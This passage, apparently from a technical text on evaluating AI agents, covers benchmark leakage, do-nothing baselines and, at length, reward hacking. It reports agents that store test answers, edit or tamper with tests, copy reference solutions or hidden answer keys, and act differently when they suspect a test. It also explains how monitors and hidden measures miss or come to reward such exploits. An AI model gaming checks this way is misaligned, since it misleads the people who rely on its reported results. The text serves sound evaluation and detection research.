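| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |
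| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the standard harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score overall. Comparisons between models should use the same harness, but a test of a finished product should use the harness its users will get.

Developers can also overfit a harness to the public games. The foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested them on the rest. On a variant of one game, such a harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. In *Schema*, Zeng and colleagues (2026) raised Claude Fable 5's score on the public games from 58.7% to 99.2% by changing only the harness. Their harness has the model write its theory of each game as a program and check it against everything observed so far. Without a test on hidden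 games, it is hard to tell how much of that gain would carry over to them.

The competition on hidden games is a stricter test because the programs run without internet access and with tight limits on computing. Faisal reports a winning score of 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The entry ran an open model on one graphics processor for nine hours, and its agents saved confirmed rules and reusable scripts in files, without training on the test games. That score is the best of the entry's submissions, so it may be slightly inflated, like the score of the best of 20 checkpoints.

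Several entrants did much worse on hidden games than on public ones. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, 2026) reports that one version of an agent scored 59.4% on the public games and another scored 16.53 on the hidden competition games. The two scores use different formulas, and time may also have contributed to the gap. The agent spent 8.2 hours on the 25 public games, and if the hidden test included all 55 private games, its nine-hour limit left about half as much time for each. ARC Prize notes that another entrant, in an earlier round, found that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard results.

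The semi-private results are harder to interpret because the foundation sends the games to companies' servers whenever it tests a model, though it considers the risk of leakage small. Its rules exclude harnesses built for the benchmark from the official leaderboard, but they can't prevent a company from training a model on imitations of the games. The rise from below 1% to 100% in eight months shows that models can now win these hidden games efficiently, but not how much of that skill comes from training on similar games.

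### What an agent can pass by doing nothing

Even a private task is a poor test if an agent can pass it without doing anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that an agent with no knowledge of the ticketing rules passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, by returning empty responses. The grader checks whether the database ends up in the correct state, and when a customer asks for something the rules forbid, the correct state is the original one.

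The problem was much smaller in the retail part of the benchmark, where an empty run passed 5 of 115 tasks, or about 4%. Evaluators should therefore measure the do-nothing score separately for each part.

An agent that does nothing passes 38 of every 100 airline tasks. Suppose a trained agent passes 60. If those include all 38 that the do-nothing agent passes, it solves only 22 of the other 62, or 35%. If it is equally good at both kinds of task, it solves 60% of each. The overall score is the same in both cases, so the evaluator should report the two groups separately.

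Tasks that an agent can pass by doing nothing should stay in the benchmark, because refusing forbidden requests is part of the job, and an agent that grants every request should fail them. Each forbidden request should be paired with a similar one that the rules allow, with credit given only if the agent handles both correctly. An agent that does nothing and an agent that approves everything then both score 0.

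Benchmark builders can catch many such problems before release by running agents whose results they can predict.

| Agent | Expected result | Likely problem if the result differs |
|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | Fails every task | The grader accepts the starting state or an empty answer |
| Takes random valid actions | Almost never succeeds | Luck is enough to pass |
| Replays a reference solution | Passes every task | The task, the solution or the grader is broken |

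The software for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, includes an agent that does nothing and one that runs the reference solution. For ARC-AGI-3, the ARC Prize Foundation ran random agents for up to a million steps per game and required that they never win a level after the introductory one. It also replayed recordings of known wins and losses to check that the games gave the same results.

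Random runs alone can't easily show that a level is safe. The foundation's limit was one random win in 10,000 attempts, and confirming that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 independent attempts without a win. Its builders therefore mapped the states that a player can reach and the actions that lead from one to another. With a complete map, they can calculate the random policy's chance $p(s)$ of winning from state $s$. It is 1 at a win, 0 at a loss, and otherwise the average over the available actions $A(s)$:

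$$p(s) = \frac{1}{|A(s)|}\sum_{a \in A(s)} p(s_a),$$

where $s_a$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. If the map is incomplete, they can still calculate bounds.

A random policy has exactly a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of one public game. That is above the limit, but the foundation accepts occasional lucky wins on introductory levels because those levels teach the controls and count for little. In a five-level game, the first level is worth a fifteenth of the score, so a random policy would gain at most about 0.02 percentage points from it on average.

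A search agent should also be compared with the same model with its search tool switched off. This baseline is the closest equivalent of a blind policy, and it measures how many questions the model can answer from memory or by guessing. The comparison should also include the untrained model with its tools, since the trained agent may have inherited most of its skill from that model.

These simple agents can't reveal every flaw in a grader. In 2026, researchers at Berkeley got near-perfect scores on most of eight agent benchmarks without solving the tasks.

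### When a model suspects a test

A held-out test is also meant to show how the agent will behave in ordinary use, but it is doubtful that it does so for language models, which often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

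This figure doesn't show that the model's suspicion changed its behavior. If it did change, a larger set of unseen tasks would only give a more precise estimate of how the model behaves in tests. This problem is more serious for claims about conduct, such as whether an agent follows the ticketing rules when nobody seems to be checking, than for claims about ability, since a model that solves a hard problem during a test is able to solve it.

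Evaluators can record how often the model's output mentions a test and compare its behaviour in runs with and without such mentions. This comparison is imperfect, because a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the tasks that prompt a mention may differ in other ways. Where privacy rules allow, records of ordinary use are a better check on how the agent behaves outside tests.

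## Testing whether the agent exploits the reward

Testing on unseen tasks cannot reveal that an agent exploits the reward if the same flawed reward scores the test. Suppose the maze agent that keeps stepping in and out of the bonus cell next to the exit averages 240 on both its training mazes and new ones, while a random policy averages 10. The agent has no generalisation gap and scores 24 times as much as the random policy, but it never leaves a maze.

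The exploit works just as well in the new mazes because they have the same bonus. The evaluator therefore has to use both new mazes and a measure that was not used in training, such as how often the agent leaves through the exit.

### A reward for the agent and a measure for the evaluator

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) builds this separation into a set of small grid environments. The agent observes only the reward $R$, while the evaluator also has a performance function that represents the intended reward $R^*$. In one environment, the agent earns reward for every tomato plant that looks watered, and it can make all of them look watered by putting a bucket over its head. The performance function counts the plants that are actually watered.

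Another environment is a boat race on a ring of eight cells, four of which have arrows pointing clockwise. The agent gets 3 points each time it enters an arrow cell moving clockwise and loses 1 point per step, and an episode lasts 100 steps. Its performance is the number of clockwise laps minus the number of anticlockwise laps. An agent that keeps moving clockwise enters an arrow cell on every second step, so its return is $50 \times 3 - 100 = 50$, and it completes 12.5 laps. An agent that moves back and forth over a single arrow also enters it on every second step, so its return is also 50, but it completes no laps.

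The next table follows both numbers through an invented training run.

| Point in training | Steps into walls | Steps round the track | Steps back and forth | Return | Laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, random actions | – | – | – | −62 | 0 |
| Early | 40 | 60 | 0 | −10 | 7.5 |
| Middle | 20 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| End | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0 |

At first the return and the number of laps both rise, because the agent is learning to sail. Then the return climbs from −10 to 50 while the laps fall from 7.5 to 0, which is the sign of reward hacking. A plot of the return alone would show steady progress. If both had fallen, the cause would more likely be an ordinary collapse in training. An agent that finds the exploit immediately never learns the task, so its performance can't fall. In that case, the warning sign is a rising return while performance stays near the level of random play.

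Leike and colleagues trained two standard algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps in each environment. In the boat race, the tomato garden and two others, both algorithms learned to collect a high reward while performing poorly. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses the same design to test agents on five of these gridworlds and on five text versions set in ordinary work, such as moving a database.

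### Substitutes for a perfect measure

Designers can write $R^*$ for a gridworld in a few lines of code, but an evaluator has to approximate it for a real task, and every approximation has drawbacks.

| Measure | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | Writing tests that demand nothing beyond the specification | Flaws that the hidden and visible tests share |
| An independently trained judge | A model call for every run, and human labels to measure the judge's errors | Unfamiliar exploits and plausible excuses |
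| Human review of a sample | Hours of expert time | Rare exploits outside the sample |
| Tasks that nobody can pass honestly | Altering tasks and checking that they are impossible | Exploits on tasks that do have an honest solution |
| Logs that the agent can't reach | Changing the software that runs and grades the agent | Shortcuts that break no technical rule |

Reviewers usually read every run that an automatic method flags, because a small random sample can easily miss rare exploits. They also read a random sample of the other runs to estimate how many exploits the method misses.

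### Hidden tests for the same task

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small parser to an operating-system kernel. Each task has a written specification and two sets of tests. The agent can run the visible tests, which check one feature at a time. The hidden tests combine the same features, as a user would, and require nothing that the specification doesn't. A reference solution passes both sets. If $s_{\text{visible}}$ and $s_{\text{hidden}}$ are the shares of tests that a program passes, the gap is

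$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}} .$$

This gap compares two measures of the same program on the same task, unlike the generalisation gap. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests in most settings, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks with reference solutions under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks with solutions over 25,000 lines. Weaker models had larger gaps.

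An agent asked to write a compiler produced a program that stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure around the agent discarded the real compiler because it kept whichever program passed more of the visible tests.

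Zhao and colleagues say that deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gaps between visible and hidden test scores have a more ordinary cause. For example, an agent that wrote a database passed 100% of the visible tests but 35% of the hidden ones because it had built each command separately and the commands did not work together. Zhao and colleagues say this was not deliberate.

Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision with a different test suite. Nobody had optimised this compiler for SpecBench's visible tests, yet it passed 97.8% of them and only 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones, which its original test suite had never checked for. Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but it looks more like the result of an incomplete test suite. A gap between the visible and hidden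 scores shows that the visible score overstates how well the program works, but someone has to inspect the program to find out why.

Making the visible tests more demanding doesn't reliably close the gap. When the experimenters added tests that combine features, the gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the compiler task grew by 25 points.

An earlier study by the same researchers tracked both kinds of measure while agents tried to speed up small programs for graphics processors over 100 steps. The visible score was the program's speed in isolation, and the hidden score was the speed of a whole training job that used it. The gap between the success rates on the two measures grew from 26.4 points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100. As in the boat race, further optimisation increasingly improved only the visible score, though some of these programs may have been honest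 attempts whose speed-up didn't carry over to the whole job.

### Tasks that nobody can pass honestly

An evaluator can avoid having to tell exploits from honest mistakes by using tasks that an agent cannot pass honestly. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) takes tasks from two programming benchmarks and changes the tests so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, a single test requires a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different answers to the same input.

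The instructions told agents to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was faulty. A correct program fails the altered tests, so the best possible score is 0%, and any pass is evidence that the agent prioritized passing the tests over following the specification. For the tasks based on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs in large software projects, the experimenters checked that both the known correct solution and the unchanged code failed the altered tests.

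GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off versions of short problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest questions, it passed only 2.9%. The rates also depended heavily on the agent's instructions and tools:

- On the conflicting contest problems, the wording of the prompt moved GPT-5's rate between 92% and 1%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, a stricter prompt lowered it only from 66% to 54%.
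- An option to hand a faulty task back to a person cut GPT-5's rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.
- Hiding the tests brought the rates close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved ordinary performance and stopped agents from editing them, though other exploits still worked.

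An exploitation rate therefore describes an agent together with its prompt and its permissions, and a report should state all three.

A pass on an impossible task doesn't reveal the agent's motive, since the agent may have misread the specification or believed that the test was more up to date. The 76% is also not an estimate of how many of GPT-5's passes on ordinary tasks are exploits, because an agent can succeed honestly on those tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) adds recognisable opportunities to cheat to existing games where an agent can still succeed honestly, so that software can check with certainty whether the agent used one. This method doesn't show whether an agent exploits flaws that nobody planted.

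### Judges and human reviewers

Without impossible tasks or planted opportunities, the evaluator needs a way to recognise exploits in ordinary runs. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared several methods on the same runs. Coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each attempted 154 hard contest problems in a folder where they could read and edit most of the tests. The experimenters held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. Software flagged any edits to the test files, language models judged the submitted programs, and people reviewed the flagged cases.

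The agents stored answers or tampered with the tests on 0.7% to 2.1% of the 145 problems with sound tests. On nine problems where the tests rejected valid answers or contained errors, the rate was 22% to 44%, or two to four problems per agent. A high rate can therefore indicate bad tests as well as a badly behaved agent.

Fourteen submissions passed the visible tests but failed a hidden test. Human reviewers classed seven of them as exploits and three as heuristics, meaning programs that handle common inputs and guess at the rest. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. An evaluator who treated every such failure as exploitation would have wrongly counted those four as exploits.

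Hidden tests also missed some bad programs. Three heuristics from Anthropic's agent passed every test because the hidden tests came from the same weak collection as the visible ones. Agents sometimes stored answers and still failed the visible tests, so an evaluator who examines only successful runs will miss some attempts to exploit the reward.

The language-model judges did better here. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed none of the known exploits. But the reviewers didn't read every unflagged submission, so the count leaves out any exploit that every method missed. There were also only 12 positive cases among 308 submissions.

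Contest programs are short, which makes them easy to judge. Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to read whole transcripts, and the models detected 86% to 89% of the exploits on contest problems but only 42% to 65% on the large software projects. In some of the missed cases, the agent had said its change was necessary for compatibility with older software, and the judge accepted this. An evaluator should therefore measure a judge's errors on tasks like the ones it will judge.

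If a model supplies the training reward, the judge should be a different model with different training. A copy of the reward model would tend to accept the wrong answers that the agent has learned to produce.

### How often agents exploit the reward

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measures how often agents take a shortcut when an honest solution exists. The tasks involve cleaning data, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing damaged files. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the right answer, while separate rules check each run's logs for exploits such as reading the grader's files or inventing an intermediate result. Each run therefore gets two scores and can be both correct and exploitative.

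The exploit rates of the 13 models ranged from 0% to 13.9%. The table shows five of these models, with their rates on harder versions of the same tasks.

| Model | Success | Exploit rate | Exploit rate, harder versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

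Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same success rate, so comparing success rates would not have shown that they differ in how often they exploit the reward. The harder versions of the tasks have the same shortcuts but take more work to solve without them, and no model had a lower exploit rate on these versions. Finding no exploits on easy tasks is therefore weak evidence that an agent won't exploit the reward on hard ones.

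DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero started from the same base model, but R1-Zero was then trained only with reinforcement learning, while V3 was trained mainly to imitate examples. The difference in their exploitation rates suggests that reinforcement learning encourages exploitation, but their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

Thaman checked 50 flagged runs by hand and found three false alarms, then checked 50 unflagged runs and found no missed exploits. With no misses in 50 runs, the true miss rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% level, which is higher than the exploit rates reported for eight of the 13 models. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they were calculated as if the steps of a task were independent observations.

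Protecting the environments better, with stricter checks, randomised intermediate results and less access to files, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%. The success rate fell only slightly, from 83.2% to 82.8%.

More recent models have produced both higher and lower rates. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, examined 3,810 passing runs on public benchmarks. They distinguish an unearned pass, where the agent didn't show the intended skill, from a violation, where there is also evidence that it knowingly exploited the evaluation to get credit. On SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, these are the shares of passed tasks with at least one violation:

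| Model | Tasks compared | Share with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

Many of the violations used reference solutions that were still in the projects' version histories. A model that stops doing this may fail the task instead, and failed tasks are excluded from the comparison. This exclusion explains little of Fable 5.1's improvement, because Fable 5's violation rate was still 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. But the models did not all have the same software or network access, so the table is a poor guide to how they behave in general. Its figures also can't be compared with Thaman's, which count failed runs too.

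Human reviewers can also find these distinctions difficult. Two of the researchers independently labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or violations, and agreed on 31. Their automatic judges matched the human label on all 31, but that test left out the eight runs the researchers disagreed on, which were the hardest to classify.

### Exploitation or honest failure

A hidden measure that disagrees with the reward doesn't by itself show that the agent exploited anything. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, illustrates this with an agent that has to match orders to delivery records. Its visible score is the share of listed orders that it has marked complete. Three scripted runs with six orders have the same visible score and the same true progress:

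| What the agent did | Visible score | True progress | Visible score after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded all six orders, three of them with errors | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Recorded three correctly, then marked all six complete | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded three correctly, then took the others off the list | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The repair undoes any known manipulation and recalculates the score. In the first run there is nothing to undo, so the score stays at 1.0. In the other two it falls to 0.5, which shows that the manipulation produced the extra credit. The evaluator can distinguish these cases without guessing at the agent's intentions, but must already know which manipulations to look for.

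Kezendirane then used language models as monitors, asking them to tell the cases apart by reading records of what the agent did. The test set contained 14 runs in which a small agent attempted an exploit, 35 honest failures and 9 honest successes. The main measure, AUC, is the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen exploit run a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen honest failure with an inflated score. Guessing gives 0.5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.64, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which was much better at the task itself, reached 0.80. With so few exploits, the 95% interval for Gemini is wide, from 0.66 to 0.93.

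Such a monitor is usable only if it raises few false alarms. Suppose a batch contains 20 exploits and 400 honest failures. At the rates in the experiment, Gemini would flag about 13 of the exploits and 11 of the failures, so about half the flagged runs would be exploits. The Llama model, with the prompt that made it flag the most runs, would flag about 19 exploits and 229 failures.

In 25 new runs, the agent raised its completion rate by adding irrelevant orders to the list and completing them. Gemini, whose instructions did not name this exploit, flagged none of the runs, although it had usually described the same behaviour accurately in an earlier round. A program with two fixed rules caught all 14 exploits in the main test with one false alarm, but its rules came from the same definitions as the labels and did not cover the new exploit either.

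Comparing several runs can help a monitor detect exploits. Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian (2026), in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, created 517 coding transcripts, about half of them with exploits. GPT-5.2's detection score, which combines missed exploits and false alarms, was 45% when it judged each transcript alone and 63% when it saw several together. It scored higher when more of the transcripts in a group were free of exploits. The method is therefore likely to work least well for an agent that exploits the reward on nearly every attempt, which leaves few honest runs for comparison.

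A transcript may leave out facts the evaluator needs, such as which protected files the agent could reach, what the grader read, and where the final score came from. In *BenchShield*, Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026) had the software that runs the evaluation record these facts. Their system was 96% accurate at determining whether an agent had used a weakness or the task merely contained one, compared with 36% for a detector that saw only the transcript.

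A vulnerable task can still have honest runs. In one example, one agent worked out which customer records belonged together, while another downloaded the hidden answers and copied them. Both received full reward. Logs can show that an agent downloaded a file, but a person or a model still has to decide whether the file was a legitimate source or an answer key.

Where it is affordable, the most direct check is to remove the suspected shortcut and run the agent again. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, define the effect of a shortcut as

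$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}} ,$$

the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it. In their paired comparisons, $G$ was between 0.45 and 1.00. If removing the shortcut leaves the score unchanged, the agent didn't need it, even if it looked at a file it shouldn't have opened. The repaired task should still allow an honest solution, or the fall in score will exaggerate the shortcut's effect.

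### When a hidden measure wears out

A hidden measure is independent only while nobody uses it to choose the agent. If developers test 20 checkpoints on the hidden tests and keep the best, those tests become part of the selection process, even though the agent never saw them. Leike and colleagues similarly say that an agent trained by looking at the performance function in their gridworlds would not count as progress.

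Part of the damage is luck, which a second test with fresh episodes removes. The rest comes from flaws in the hidden measure itself, and is harder to remove. Suppose a candidate's hidden score is

$$H = Q + B ,$$

where $Q$ is its true quality and $B$ is credit that it gets from those flaws. If the two are independent and normally distributed across candidates, the share of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate that comes from the flaws is

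$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_B^2} .$$

With standard deviations of 2 points for quality and 1 for the flaws, the best of 20 candidates leads the average by about 4.2 points, of which 0.8 comes from the flaws. Late in development, the candidates may differ much less in quality. If the standard deviation for quality falls to 0.5, the flaws account for 80% of the lead. Running the same tests again doesn't help, because a candidate that benefits from a flaw once will benefit from it every time.

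A measure becomes unreliable even faster when the agent gets feedback from it. If a hidden test of 100 yes-or-no questions returns only the total score, an agent can work out every answer within 101 submissions by changing one answer at a time and watching the total, without understanding any of the questions. Shao, Chen and colleagues cite cases from the construction of EdgeBench, another agent benchmark, where agents reconstructed hidden targets from feedback and overfitted to a judge that reused its random seeds.

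A monitor can become unreliable in the same way. If developers penalise every run that the monitor flags, training favours both honest behaviour and exploits that the monitor misses. A drop in flags could then mean that the agent is behaving more honestly or that its exploits are going undetected. Distinguishing the two requires a measure that is not used in training.

Developers can keep hidden measures reliable for longer by having two. They can use one during development, treating it as part of the reward from then on, and reserve the other for the final evaluation. The reserved measure should be of a different kind, such as human review in addition to hidden tests, because new tests written the same way tend to have the same flaws. Developers should also record each use of either measure and limit the feedback the agent receives.

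New measurements are needed after a known exploit is repaired, because blocking one exploit can leave others open. In one of their case studies, Luo and colleagues blocked the route that an agent had used to reach protected information, and a replay of the old exploit failed as it should. They then ran agents again on the repaired task, judged the new passes by the original standard, and found that the same information was still available by another route.
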